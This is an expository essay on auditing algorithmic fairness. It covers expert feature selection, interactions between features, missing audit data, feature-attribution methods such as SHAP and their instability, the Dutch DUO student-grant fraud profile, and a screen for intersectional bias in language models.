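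A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give auditors a model with 20 features, ask each of them to name the five that contribute most to the gap between men and women, and compare their answers with the true top five. Someone choosing at random would get 1.25 right on average, so a group of auditors who averaged three would clearly have some skill.

The researchers would have to decide in advance which ranking counts as correct. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, divided patients into groups in 15 ways, such as by race, and compared error rates between the groups. Ranking the 15 divisions by the size of the gap in error rates gave a different order from ranking them by the number of diseases for which the gap was statistically significant, with a rank correlation of only 0.56.

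The largest gaps came from three pairs of features, one of which was race and type of insurance, but some of the groups these pairs created had only 30 to 45 patients. The audit team had not planned significance tests for the pairs, so it did not treat their gaps as findings. An auditor who ranked race and insurance first would be right about the size of the gap in this data, but the gap might not appear among other patients.

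## What does an audit miss when feature impact is misjudged?

Experts often misjudge which features predict outcomes, and nobody has measured how often auditors do the same. But we can work out how much an audit misses when an auditor chooses the wrong features. It misses the most among pairs of features, because an auditor who drops a feature also drops every pair that contains it.

### How a short list removes pairs

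Twenty features make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If an auditor keeps only the five features an expert considers most influential, 10 pairs remain. Wrongly leaving out a feature also excludes the 19 pairs that contain it. The audit includes an important pair only if the expert recognises both of its features. An expert who recognises each relevant feature 80% of the time, independently of the others, therefore keeps only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the important pairs.

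Suppose four of the 190 pairs would reveal a serious inequality. If the auditor draws ten pairs at random, the chance of missing all four is

180/190 × 179/189 × 178/188 × 177/187 = 0.80

A random draw therefore finds at least one important pair about 20% of the time, so expert judgement is useful only if it finds one more often.

Choosing five features differs slightly from drawing ten separate pairs, because the ten pairs overlap. If the four important pairs have no features in common, five random features still include at least one important pair 20% of the time. If all four pairs share one feature, such as ethnicity, the figure falls to 16%. In that case, an expert who knows only that ethnicity matters and picks the other four features at random includes at least one important pair 65% of the time, while an expert who leaves ethnicity out includes none.

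The right benchmark also depends on which pairs the auditor counts. If four of the 20 features are protected attributes, only 70 of the 190 pairs contain at least one of them, and ten random draws from those 70 would find at least one of four important pairs 47% of the time. An expert who succeeded in 40% of audits would look skilled compared with random draws from all 190 pairs, but worse than chance compared with draws from the 70.

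A few audits can't show whether an expert has skill. Someone who finds an important pair in four audits out of ten has doubled the 20% rate, but random draws would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Scoring the expert also requires knowing which pairs mattered, which means using one of the methods that search all the pairs.

### When each feature looks harmless by itself

An expert could judge each feature correctly on its own and still choose the wrong pairs. The table shows invented approval rates for two lenders, each with equal numbers of applicants in the four groups.

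| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 80% | 80% |
| Older men | 60% | 40% |
| Younger women | 60% | 40% |
| Older women | 40% | 80% |
| Gap by sex | 20 points | none |
| Gap by age | 20 points | none |
| Interaction | none | 80 points |

At Lender A, sex and age both have a large effect on approval, so an auditor who ranks features one at a time would test this pair first. Being older and being a woman each lower approval by 20 points, and older women are 40 points below younger men. The auditor could have worked out that 40-point difference by adding the two separate gaps, but should still report it.

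At Lender B, men and women are both approved 60% of the time, and so are younger and older applicants. An expert would be right to say that neither sex nor age affects approvals on average. But older men and younger women are approved half as often as the other two groups, and an auditor who dropped both features would miss this disparity.

Such perfect cancellation requires the right mix of applicants. If 70% of Lender B's male applicants and 70% of its female applicants were younger, it would approve 68% of men and 52% of women. The auditor would notice this gap but might conclude that the lender treats women worse in general, although it approves older women as often as any other group. The size of a single-feature gap can therefore change with the mix of applicants even when the lender treats each of the four groups as before.

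### Features missing from the audit data

A misjudged feature can also distort the measurement of a simple gap between two groups when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete data. Data protection law encourages organisations to share no more personal data than necessary, so somebody has to decide which features the auditor can do without.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of this kind with two sets of American records. In the first, the model predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. In the second, it predicted which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits.

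The researchers first measured the racial gap with complete data. For the parole model, this was the difference in how often it predicted that Black and white people would reoffend. For the insurance model, it was the average difference in two rates: how often the model correctly predicted that people had insurance, and how often it wrongly did so. They then removed features from the audit data, starting with those that contributed least to the model's predictions, and measured the gap again.

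Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To study large ones, the researchers changed the race labels so that 95% of the people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. The table shows how often the new estimate stayed within the 95% confidence interval from the complete data.

| Audit | 1 feature removed | 6 features removed | 12 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, small gap | 93% | 92% | 54% |
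| Reoffending, large gap | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Insurance, small gap | 61% | 5% | under 1% |
| Insurance, large gap | 51% | under 1% | under 1% |

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor can lose unimportant features and still reach the same verdict, but that losing a single important one can mislead the auditor. When the true gap was large, missing features pulled the estimated gap towards zero, so an auditor might report that a biased model was fair.

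The table supports a more cautious reading of the first conclusion. The researchers put the limit at five to seven unimportant features for the parole data and only two or three for the insurance data, where the predictions depended on more of the features. But in the parole audit with a large gap, removing just the least important feature put 88% of the estimates outside the original interval. Such an estimate can still identify the right group, so the verdict may not change, but an auditor who needs to know the size of the gap can tolerate much less error.

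The large gaps were also artificial. The researchers assigned race according to the complete model's predictions, so almost anything that changed those predictions would weaken their link with race. Real disparities might shrink less.

In the loan score, years at address produces 6 points of the 8-point gap between men and women. If the auditor has no data on years at address and enters the same value for everyone, the measured gap falls to 2 points. If postcode is missing instead, the gap stays at 8, even though postcode affects scores more than any other feature. Zaccour and colleagues removed features in order of their importance to the predictions, so their experiment does not show what happens when an auditor lacks a feature that has little effect on predictions but a large effect on the gap.

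An organisation can avoid this problem by handing over the decisions the model made. The auditor can then compare the groups directly, and missing features don't change the overall gap. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection system for childcare benefits using only tables of correct and incorrect decisions for each group. Its statistics later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Even with such data, a poor choice of features can still hide the cause of the gap and any pairs the auditor fails to request.

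Adding pairs can also make the estimates less reliable, because each pair divides the records into smaller groups. In one of the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, the true gap was 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. With samples of 500, 25% did. An auditor with few records therefore has a good reason to keep the list short, as long as it includes the right features.

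### Adjusting for the wrong features

Once auditors find a gap between groups, they often check whether it remains among people who are similar in other ways. For example, they may adjust for income by comparing men and women with the same income. An expert usually decides which features to adjust for, and the obvious choices are those that best predict the outcome.

Adjusting for the feature that most affects scores can leave a gap between groups unexplained, because a feature can account for the gap only if it is related to both the outcome and the group. In the loan score, adjusting for postcode would remove the largest source of variation in scores but none of the gap between men and women. Adjusting for years at address would remove three quarters of the gap.

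Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, demonstrated this with simulated data in which they knew the right answer. They used a measure called conditional mutual information:

I(Y; G | X) = E[ log ( p(G, Y | X) / ( p(G | X) × p(Y | X) ) ) ]

Here Y is the outcome, G is the group and X is the set of features the auditor adjusts for. If group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same features, the probability of any combination of the two is the product of their separate probabilities. The fraction is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. A result above zero means a person's group still gives information about the outcome after the adjustment.

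The simulation had 30 features. Five were related to both group and outcome, eight predicted only the outcome, and 17 were noise. The group had no effect of its own on the outcome. The researchers always adjusted for the eight outcome-only features and the noise, and added the five shared features one at a time. They drew the strengths of all the relationships from the same range, so the eight outcome-only features together would normally predict the outcome better than the five shared features.

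The measure is certain to be zero only when the auditor adjusts for all five shared features. An auditor who adjusted for the eight outcome predictors alone would find that group and outcome were still related, and might wrongly accuse the decision-maker of treating the groups differently. Rudoler and colleagues conclude that adjusting for good predictors of the outcome is not the same as adjusting for what connects the outcome to the group.

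An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and adjust away a real inequality. Rudoler and colleagues analysed records of 20,798 American law students, including their admission test scores, grades and family income. Based on these features, the average predicted chance of passing the bar exam was 19 percentage points higher for white students than for others. But after adjustment for the same features, the remaining relationship between race and passing was 0.0001, with a confidence interval that included zero. An auditor who adjusted for these features could therefore report almost no gap, while another could report a large one from the same data.

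The second auditor's claim that the process is fair depends on whether test scores and grades are a legitimate basis for the decision, which the statistics cannot show. Rudoler and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals are unreliable when the true value is exactly zero, so the result does not prove that race carries no further information.

Their second dataset shows how easily an audit can adjust for a proxy. It covered 49,531 Americans, and the outcome was earning more than $50,000 a year. The average predicted chance of earning that much was 18 percentage points higher for men than for women, but after adjustment the association with sex was only 0.0008. One of the 11 features adjusted for was "relationship", which records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife. For married people, adjusting for that feature is almost the same as adjusting for sex.

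### A fraud profile built on experience

In one documented case, staff experience determined the features of the Dutch student-grant score, which were age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. The education ministry commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that ran the score. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents.

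The profile began in a workshop where fraud investigators, grant officials, and staff from the population register and the ministry shared what they had seen in practice. DUO then built the profile from data it already held. In 2010, investigators visited about 80 addresses selected using the profile, and DUO used the results to refine it. The designers also asked whether the profile seemed logical, which PwC describes as a test of common sense. No expert inside or outside the agency formally validated it.

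The 80 visits could not show whether the profile worked, because nobody compared the results with visits to students the profile had not selected. DUO collected suitable data later, when it checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. But it used these samples to estimate how much misuse there was and how well the checks deterred it, and did not change the profile.

When researchers finally used the samples to test the features, age and type of education predicted misuse too weakly to justify using them, according to the education ministry's letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW (2024). Distance from the parents' home had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education. The workshop's simple sum of three scores could not express this interaction. The profile gave its highest scores to vocational students living near their parents,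 a group for which the samples did not show that distance predicted misuse.

PwC found that the profile flagged 26% of the students in the samples who were misusing the grant and 24% of those who were not, so it did little better than picking students at random. The samples probably contained few misusers, which makes the exact figures uncertain.

DUO's yearly reports did not show this. They covered costs, savings and the share of checked students who lost the higher grant. About a third of the roughly 26,800 home visits between 2012 and 2023 uncovered misuse. Managers who never asked how much misuse random visits would have found could easily have seen that rate as a success.

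The features also correlated with students' origins. Vocational education has a higher share of students with a migration background than university does. Children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average, although that finding comes from families with parents over 55, not students specifically. As early as February 2010, documents for the project's steering group noted that most of the selected students were in vocational education and had surnames that did not sound Dutch. Nobody responded to this warning by examining the profile more closely.

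In 2022 the minister asked DUO whether it used algorithms to select people, and made clear that the question went beyond nationality. DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria derived from nationality. None of the three features was derived from nationality, but DUO did not say whether they produced unequal results. The matter became public only after journalists asked lawyers about their clients. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO later hired to examine the process, reports that 367 of the 376 students these lawyers had represented had a migration background.

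Bias also arose after the profile ranked the students, when staff reviewed the files and decided whom to visit. For example, they skipped students in shared student houses, where few people with a migration background live. PwC compared students from neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with all other students. It adapted a rule that US agencies use and called a step biased if the other students were less than 80% as likely to be selected as those from these neighbourhoods. The file review failed this test in every year PwC examined, while the profile failed it only in 2014, 2017 and 2022. An auditor who looked only at the profile's three features would have missed the more consistent source of bias.

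PwC's choice of feature also limited its own audit. It used neighbourhoods because it had no data on individual students' backgrounds, and it found bias in the decisions made after home visits in only one year. Statistics Netherlands then supplied data on students' actual origins. In a second letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW (2024) said that the bias seemed stronger than PwC had found and appeared to extend to the home visits, although the two studies used different methods and could not be compared exactly.

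DUO has selected students at random since the summer of 2023. The ministry does not want random selection to be permanent, because it expects a well-designed profile to find more misuse with fewer needless visits. In April 2026, it was still working with DUO on a replacement (Ministerie van OCW, 2026).

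## Can feature-importance scores replace the expert's list?

An auditor who distrusts an expert's list can try screening, which means using data to rank features or pairs of features and auditing the highest-ranked first. Single features are usually ranked by attribution scores, which are the shares of a model's output or of a group gap that a method assigns to each feature.

### Three ways to score a feature

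The simplest method is permutation. The auditor shuffles one feature's values among the applicants, so that each person gets, for example, another applicant's years at address, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, the feature's permutation score is 6 points. To get an occlusion score, the auditor trains a new model without the feature and compares its accuracy with the original model's.

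Both methods change one feature while the others stay in place. Shapley values instead add the features in every possible order and average what each one contributes:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j, and d is the number of features. For one applicant's prediction, v(S) is the average prediction for people who share that applicant's values on the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

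Suppose a model uses income and years at address to predict an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Its average prediction is 60% for all applicants, 70% for applicants with the same income as one particular woman, and 50% for those with her years at address. Its prediction for the woman herself is 80%.

| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of years at address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 − 60 = 10 | 80 − 70 = 10 |
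| Years at address first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Shapley value (average) | 20 | 0 |

The two values add up to 20, the difference between her prediction and the average. But years at address has a value of zero, even though it moves the prediction by 10 points in either order, because the two movements cancel out.

SHAP, the software that the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread, calculates such values for each person. To rank features overall, it averages the size of each feature's values, ignoring their signs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that for a weighted average like the loan score, each value is the feature's weight times how far the person is above or below the average for that feature. If the average for years at address is 50, someone with 40 gets 0.3 × (40 − 50) = −3 points.

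Feature-importance scores are hard to test because nobody knows the true importance of features in real data. Katakam (2026) points out in *AGOP-IxG* that asking experts whether the scores look plausible is circular. That test would be especially unhelpful to an auditor who wanted to use the scores to check the experts.

Katakam therefore generated data in which only five or six of 20 features mattered and trained a neural network on it. SHAP assigned 16% of its credit to irrelevant features when the outcome depended on a weighted sum, 41% when the relationships were curved, and 50% when the outcome depended mainly on interactions between features. This was much better than spreading the credit evenly over all 20 features, which would have given the irrelevant ones 70% to 75%. Some of the misplaced credit may accurately describe the network, which had fitted the random errors in its training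 data and so may have used irrelevant features.

### Scoring features by the group gap

An auditor who ranks features by their influence on predictions can investigate the wrong one. In the loan score, SHAP would rank postcode first, as effective importance did, although postcode contributes nothing to the gap between men and women.

The same SHAP values can answer the auditor's question if the auditor compares their averages for men and women. With equal numbers of each, the SHAP value for years at address averages +3 points for men and -3 for women, which accounts for 6 points of the 8-point gap. Income accounts for the other 2. Permutation gives the same answer, because shuffling years at address leaves men and women with the same average on it and reduces the gap to 2 points.

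Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, extend this idea to any model and any measure of bias:

score of feature j = gap without j − gap with all features

A negative score means the feature widens the gap. Years at address would score −6 and income −2. The researchers propose a permutation version and an occlusion version, and both involve training a new model for every feature.

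To reduce the computation the occlusion version needs, they use "minipatches", which are small random pieces of the data. In their case studies, each piece contained a fifth of the people and a fifth of the features. They trained 2,000 small models, one per piece, and measured each model's gap among people outside its piece. A feature's score is the average gap of the models trained without it minus the average gap of all the models.

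Because each feature is missing from four fifths of the models, this score is a fifth of the difference in average gap between models without the feature and models with it. If the average gap is 10 points without a feature and 15 points with it, the difference is −5 and the score is −1. An auditor can use such scores to rank features, but should not treat them as how many points removing a feature would shrink the gap.

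Little and colleagues first tested both versions on simulated data with ten features. Five predicted the outcome, and two of those five also differed between groups. Both versions correctly gave those two features strongly negative fairness scores. The test was easy because the features were almost uncorrelated.

They then applied the minipatch version to two well-known datasets. In the first, the model predicted which of 45,222 American adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Being recorded as a husband widened the gap between men and women the most, as most experts would have guessed. The effect of working hours was less obvious, since they widened the gap but also made the predictions much more accurate. In the second dataset, of 1,000 German loan applicants, the length and size of the loan helped predict credit risk without widening the gap by sex.

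Strong correlations between features cause problems for these scores, as they do for lenders who remove one feature at a time. If the lender also records how long applicants have been on the electoral register at their address, a model retrained without one of the two features can use the other, so both look harmless. Little and colleagues acknowledge that their permutation score has this weakness and suggest shuffling correlated features together. Minipatches also help, because a small model that uses one of the two features usually lacks the other.

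### When the ranking depends on the training run

Correlation can also make a ranking change each time someone trains the model. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied this in gradient boosting. This common method builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it.

If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one of them because of a tiny numerical difference. The remaining errors then slightly favour the same feature, so later trees keep choosing it. Another training run may start with the other feature. The two models make almost the same predictions, but SHAP ranks the features differently. Adding more trees to a single model makes this worse.

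In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no method of ranking features can be faithful, stable and complete if some good models rely more on feature A and others more on feature B. A faithful ranking matches the importance of features in the model it describes, a stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. A complete ranking has to put either A or B first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, A comes first even for the models that rely more on B, so the ranking is not faithful to those models.

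The paper's fairness theorem applies this argument to an audit of a single model. It assumes that a proxy and an ordinary feature are strongly correlated and have similar average importance across training runs. The audit flags the proxy if the proxy ranks above the ordinary feature. Under the theorem, this happens with probability one half, apart from a small error term, so two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

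The theorem defines "similar" too loosely. It allows the difference in average importance, Δ, to be almost twice σ, the amount by which the difference typically varies between training runs. But the proof treats the two features as interchangeable, which requires Δ to be zero. Elsewhere the paper gives the probability that a training run ranks the less important feature first as Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve. This probability is one half when Δ is zero and becomes much lower as Δ grows.

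| Difference in average importance | Less important feature ranks first | Two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (either feature) | 50% |
| Half of σ | 31% | 43% |
| Equal to σ | 16% | 27% |
| Twice σ | 2% | 4% |

The coin flip is therefore the extreme case, although an auditor would also worry about a 27% chance of disagreement.

Some pairs in real data are close to that extreme. In a dataset of tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 models, where 50% would mean a random order. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a set of 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 in that set, but age contributed three times as much.

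They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of them, and in 93% of those with at least 20 features. A dataset counted as unstable if a single pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models, so it could qualify even if most of its ranking stayed the same. In the tumour data, 37% of pairs were unstable, falling to 23% when the researchers calculated every model's scores on the same patients.

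Using another scoring method may not help. On the tumour data, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation scores, compared with 41% under SHAP in the same test. Under a version of SHAP meant to reflect what would happen if someone changed a feature, the order of two features with equal effects still flipped about half the time.

The objection is weaker when the auditor wants to know about one particular model. If a training run happens to favour postcode, the resulting model really does rely more on postcode, and its auditor would be right to report that. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Problems arise when the lender retrains the model and keeps relying on the old audit, or when an auditor treats one model's ranking as a fact about the applicants. Even then, the order of two similar features matters only if the auditor examines one and skips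 the other.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their scores, a method they call DASH. In the full version, the auditor trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps those that predict about as well as the best one, and selects up to 30 of these that differ most in the features they use. The auditor then averages their SHAP values and checks how much each feature's score varies between models. If neither of two features consistently scores higher than the other, the auditor reports a tie.

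Most of the benefit comes from the averaging. Caraker and colleagues measured how closely rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, the full method and simple retraining with different random numbers both scored about 0.98, while choosing the single best model scored 0.96. On the tumour data, the full method scored 0.93, simple retraining 0.86 and the single best model only 0.38. There was little to gain when correlations were weaker.

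Some pairs of features need many models. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the auditor needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models. For the most unstable pair in the tumour data, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the auditor needs about 120. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement among averages of 50, but it apparently drew them from only 50 models, which would make every average the same.

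Averaging has a drawback for fairness audits, because the average describes the models a lender could have trained instead of the one that rejected an applicant. If postcode and income are tied on average but the lender's current model relies heavily on postcode, the tie hides that reliance, which the auditor needs to know about. When someone needs to examine a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's scores alongside the average, with a warning. The auditor also needs the training data and permission to use it, which an outside auditor may not have.

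A tie can still be useful to applicants. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of rejected applicants. After averaging, the main reason was stable for everyone. A lender could also have avoided much of the problem by giving "income" as the reason.

### The same predictions with different top features

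Averaging models of one type does not account for disagreement between types. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the models' SHAP values only for the roughly 68% of cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. This gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of their top three features. The figure was 87.6% for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression. This is a strict test of agreement, since a swap between the third and fourth features can be enough to count as a difference. Only 8% of pairs had no top-three feature in common. An auditor could therefore expect two models to share at least one top-three feature, but not all three.

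Sometimes the main reason for a decision differed between the models. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, prior convictions received the most credit in XGBoost, a tree-based model (38%), while age received the most in the logistic regression (42%). In the American income data, the top features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression.

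Thackshanaramana notes that an audit would flag sex in the second income model but not in the first. Because "relationship" can stand in for sex, an auditor who knew what that feature meant would be suspicious of both models, but an auditor cannot learn that meaning from the SHAP ranking.

To rule out randomness in training as the cause, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with different random numbers. The rankings matched perfectly, whereas those of XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.37, so the type of model matters. The perfect match doesn't show that retraining is harmless, though. It probably occurred because the training involved no random sampling, a condition under which Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical rankings every time. When they gave it different samples of the data, many pairs of features changed order.

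These differences matter most to auditors who cannot examine the real model. They often build a stand-in that imitates its decisions and explain that instead. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can change with the stand-in the auditor chooses, so an organisation could dispute an unfavourable result by building a different stand-in.

Two methods can also disagree about the same model. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model gave a 30-year-old a 23.5% chance of having diabetes. Age raised the prediction according to SHAP but lowered it according to the researchers' own method. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when a feature changes, while the other method measures how much knowing the feature helps someone guess the prediction. Both methods ranked glucose as the most important feature.

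A developer can also build a model so that common explanation methods hide a feature it uses. For this reason, Rawal and colleagues consider these methods poorly suited to auditing closed systems. The auditor can partly guard against this by measuring how the organisation's real decisions differ between groups, because that difference does not depend on any explanation.

### Checking an expert's list against a ranking

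An auditor can use a feature-importance ranking to challenge an expert's list. It helps if the expert writes the list first, because people can easily find reasons for a ranking they have already seen. Suppose the lender's expert names income, postcode and age as the likely sources of the gap between men and women, but years at address ranks first in the attribution scores, with 6 of the gap's 8 points. The expert now has to address that feature, and may be able to explain its score, perhaps by pointing to an error in the records.

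The auditor should not drop the expert's other suggestions just because they scored low. The scoring method may have assigned their importance to a correlated feature, or the lender may never have recorded the information the expert had in mind. If one member of a strongly correlated group ranks high, the auditor should examine the whole group.

The 6 points describe how the score works. They do not show whether moving house makes anyone less likely to repay, why women in this population have moved more recently, or whether the lender may use the feature. In the American income data, the attribution score for working hours is the same whether one regards them as a fair measure of effort or as a result of who looks after the children.

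A ranking of single features can also miss a disparity that depends on two of them, like the one at Lender B. Shuffling age there leaves approval rates for men and women equal, so age scores zero for the gap by sex. To find this disparity, the auditor has to look at age and sex together.

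## How can an auditor screen all pairs of features?

An auditor can examine the four approval rates for one pair of features directly, but screening every pair produces hundreds of figures and requires a rule for picking out the ones that matter. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of language models commonly use a bad rule, because it counts two separate biases as an interaction. They propose replacing it with the Additive Intersectional Screen.

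### Why separate effects can look like an interaction

The common rule flags a group if its results are further from some reference point than the results for either of its attributes alone. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a language model that rates how anxious and depressed people are. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If these effects add up, a Muslim woman gets both increases, so by Pythagoras' theorem she is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. Since 5 is more than 3 or 4, the common rule flags Muslim women, even though the model shows no bias towards them beyond its biases towards women and towards Muslims.

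The rule can also miss real interactions. If being Muslim lowered the anxiety rating instead, the two effects would nearly cancel. A Muslim woman could then stay close to the reference point even if the combination had an effect of its own.

The first mistake is hard to avoid when an auditor measures only one outcome, such as the approval rate. If two disadvantages add up, each lowers the rate, so a group with both always does worse than a group with only one.

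### How the screen works

The auditor first fits a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and includes no interactions. Each person's residual is their actual result minus the result the regression predicts. The auditor then averages the residuals of everyone who shares a combination of two values, such as "older" and "woman". If there are several outcomes, the auditor combines their averages into a single distance, again using Pythagoras' theorem.

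The table applies these steps to the lender from the first section, which had equal numbers of applicants in all four groups.

| Group | Approval rate | Prediction from separate effects | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Older men | 70% | 65% | +5 points |
| Younger women | 55% | 50% | +5 points |
| Older women | 45% | 50% | −5 points |

This is the same interaction as the minus 20 points calculated earlier from younger men's approval rate. The regression spreads it evenly over the four groups, so all four have a distance of 5, and the auditor cannot tell from the screen which of them the lender treats unusually.

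The auditor then checks whether a distance could be due to chance. A common test shuffles the identity labels, so that each person keeps their results but gets someone else's sex and age. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the separate effects of sex and age. Real data with one bias for sex and another for age will therefore look extreme by comparison, even if the two biases only add up without interacting.

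The screen keeps the separate effects in its comparison data. It randomly flips the sign of each person's residual and adds it to their predicted result. A real interaction pushes everyone in a group in the same direction, so the random flips cancel it out. Rahul and colleagues created 2,000 artificial datasets this way and recalculated every distance in each one.

The last step accounts for the number of tests, because a 5% risk of error on each of the 738 combinations tested would produce about 37 false flags. The screen first rescales each distance by how much it varies by chance, since averages for small groups vary more. It then finds the largest rescaled distance in each artificial dataset. It flags a combination in the real data only if its rescaled distance is larger than 95% of these maximums. This is meant to limit the chance of even one false flag in the whole search to 5%.

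Auditors have simpler ways to control false flags. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Holm correction applies that stricter threshold to the strongest result, then relaxes it slightly for each one after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of flags that are false, so it allows some false flags but finds more real effects.

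Rahul and colleagues tried all three corrections with a rival method that tests each question separately. Holm gave almost the same flags as Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more real interactions but many more false ones. But the rival method already underestimated chance variation, so the extra false ones are weak evidence against using Benjamini–Hochberg with a better test.

### Tests with known interactions

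Rahul and colleagues tested how often the screen is right using 150 datasets. They built the datasets from language models' real answers, keeping the separate effects but removing all interactions, and then added interactions of a known size. The table shows the results for answers on a continuous scale.

| Rule | Comparison data | False flags per dataset with no interactions | Planted interactions found | Correct flags, with interactions planted |
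|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Common rule | Flipped residuals | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive Intersectional Screen | Flipped residuals | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Changing the comparison data removed nearly all the false flags, even with the common rule. In the last two rows, the screen's advantage is that it found more of the real interactions, 84% against 32%. But the researchers had planted interactions in combinations that the screen had flagged in real answers, and they concede that this was not "a fair contest".

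A more neutral test planted one interaction of a chosen size and direction. When a large interaction pushed a group further in the direction of its attributes' separate effects, the common rule detected it 93% of the time and the screen 90%. When the interaction was at a right angle to those effects, the common rule detected it 35% of the time and the screen 97%. This can happen when, for example, the interaction changes a trait that neither attribute affects alone.

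Right angles require at least two outcomes, so an auditor who looks only at approval rates would gain less from the new distance. The distance would still help the auditor find interactions that partly offset a disadvantage, and the better comparison data would help in any case.

The screen made more mistakes when the answers were whole numbers, as in most questionnaires. Rounding can create an interaction that the underlying scores don't have. Suppose a person's underlying score is 3.1 and each of two attributes raises it by 0.3. A person with one of the attributes has a score of 3.4, so the recorded answer stays at 3. A person with both has a score of 3.7, and the recorded answer jumps to 4.

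When answers were rounded, the screen raised at least one flag in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction. This figure excludes flags on combinations where rounding alone created an interaction large enough to detect. The researchers' registered plan implied counting every flag, which raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives they tested did worse, with rates of 73% to 100%.

The same problem affects loan approvals, because a yes-or-no decision is the coarsest kind of rounding. Suppose scores follow a bell curve within each group and younger men average two standard deviations above the cut-off, so 98% of them get a loan. Being older lowers the average score by one standard deviation, and so does being a woman. The lender then approves 84% of older men and 84% of younger women. Adding the two effects predicts that about 70% of older women will be approved, but only 50% are. The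 approval rates therefore have an interaction of about 20 points, although the scores have none. Older women do lose those loans, but an auditor would find no special rule against them.

### What the screen found in 13 language models

Rahul and colleagues then used the screen on 13 language models with publicly available weights. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Each model answered 82 questionnaire items about every person, covering traits such as extraversion, anxiety and depression.

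When the researchers summarised the answers as nine trait scores, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations, or 3.0%. The common rule with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%. Only about nine combinations per model appeared on both lists, so most of the combinations the screen flagged were not on the common rule's list.

About a third of the screen's flags were for combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation, although these combinations made up less than 2% of those tested. Not all of these flags were separate findings, because one strong interaction changes the residuals of related combinations. Once the researchers allowed for the interaction between "transgender person" and "queer", the interaction between "man" and "queer" remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models where it had been flagged.

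Many of the weaker flags were unreliable. Only about half of all flagged combinations were significant again in a new sample of people. Rewording the prompts also changed the direction of some effects. With the original wording, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points less anxious (on a scale from 0 to 21) than expected from the two labels separately. With other wordings, this difference weakened or disappeared in most models. An auditor should treat a single flag as a reason to look further.

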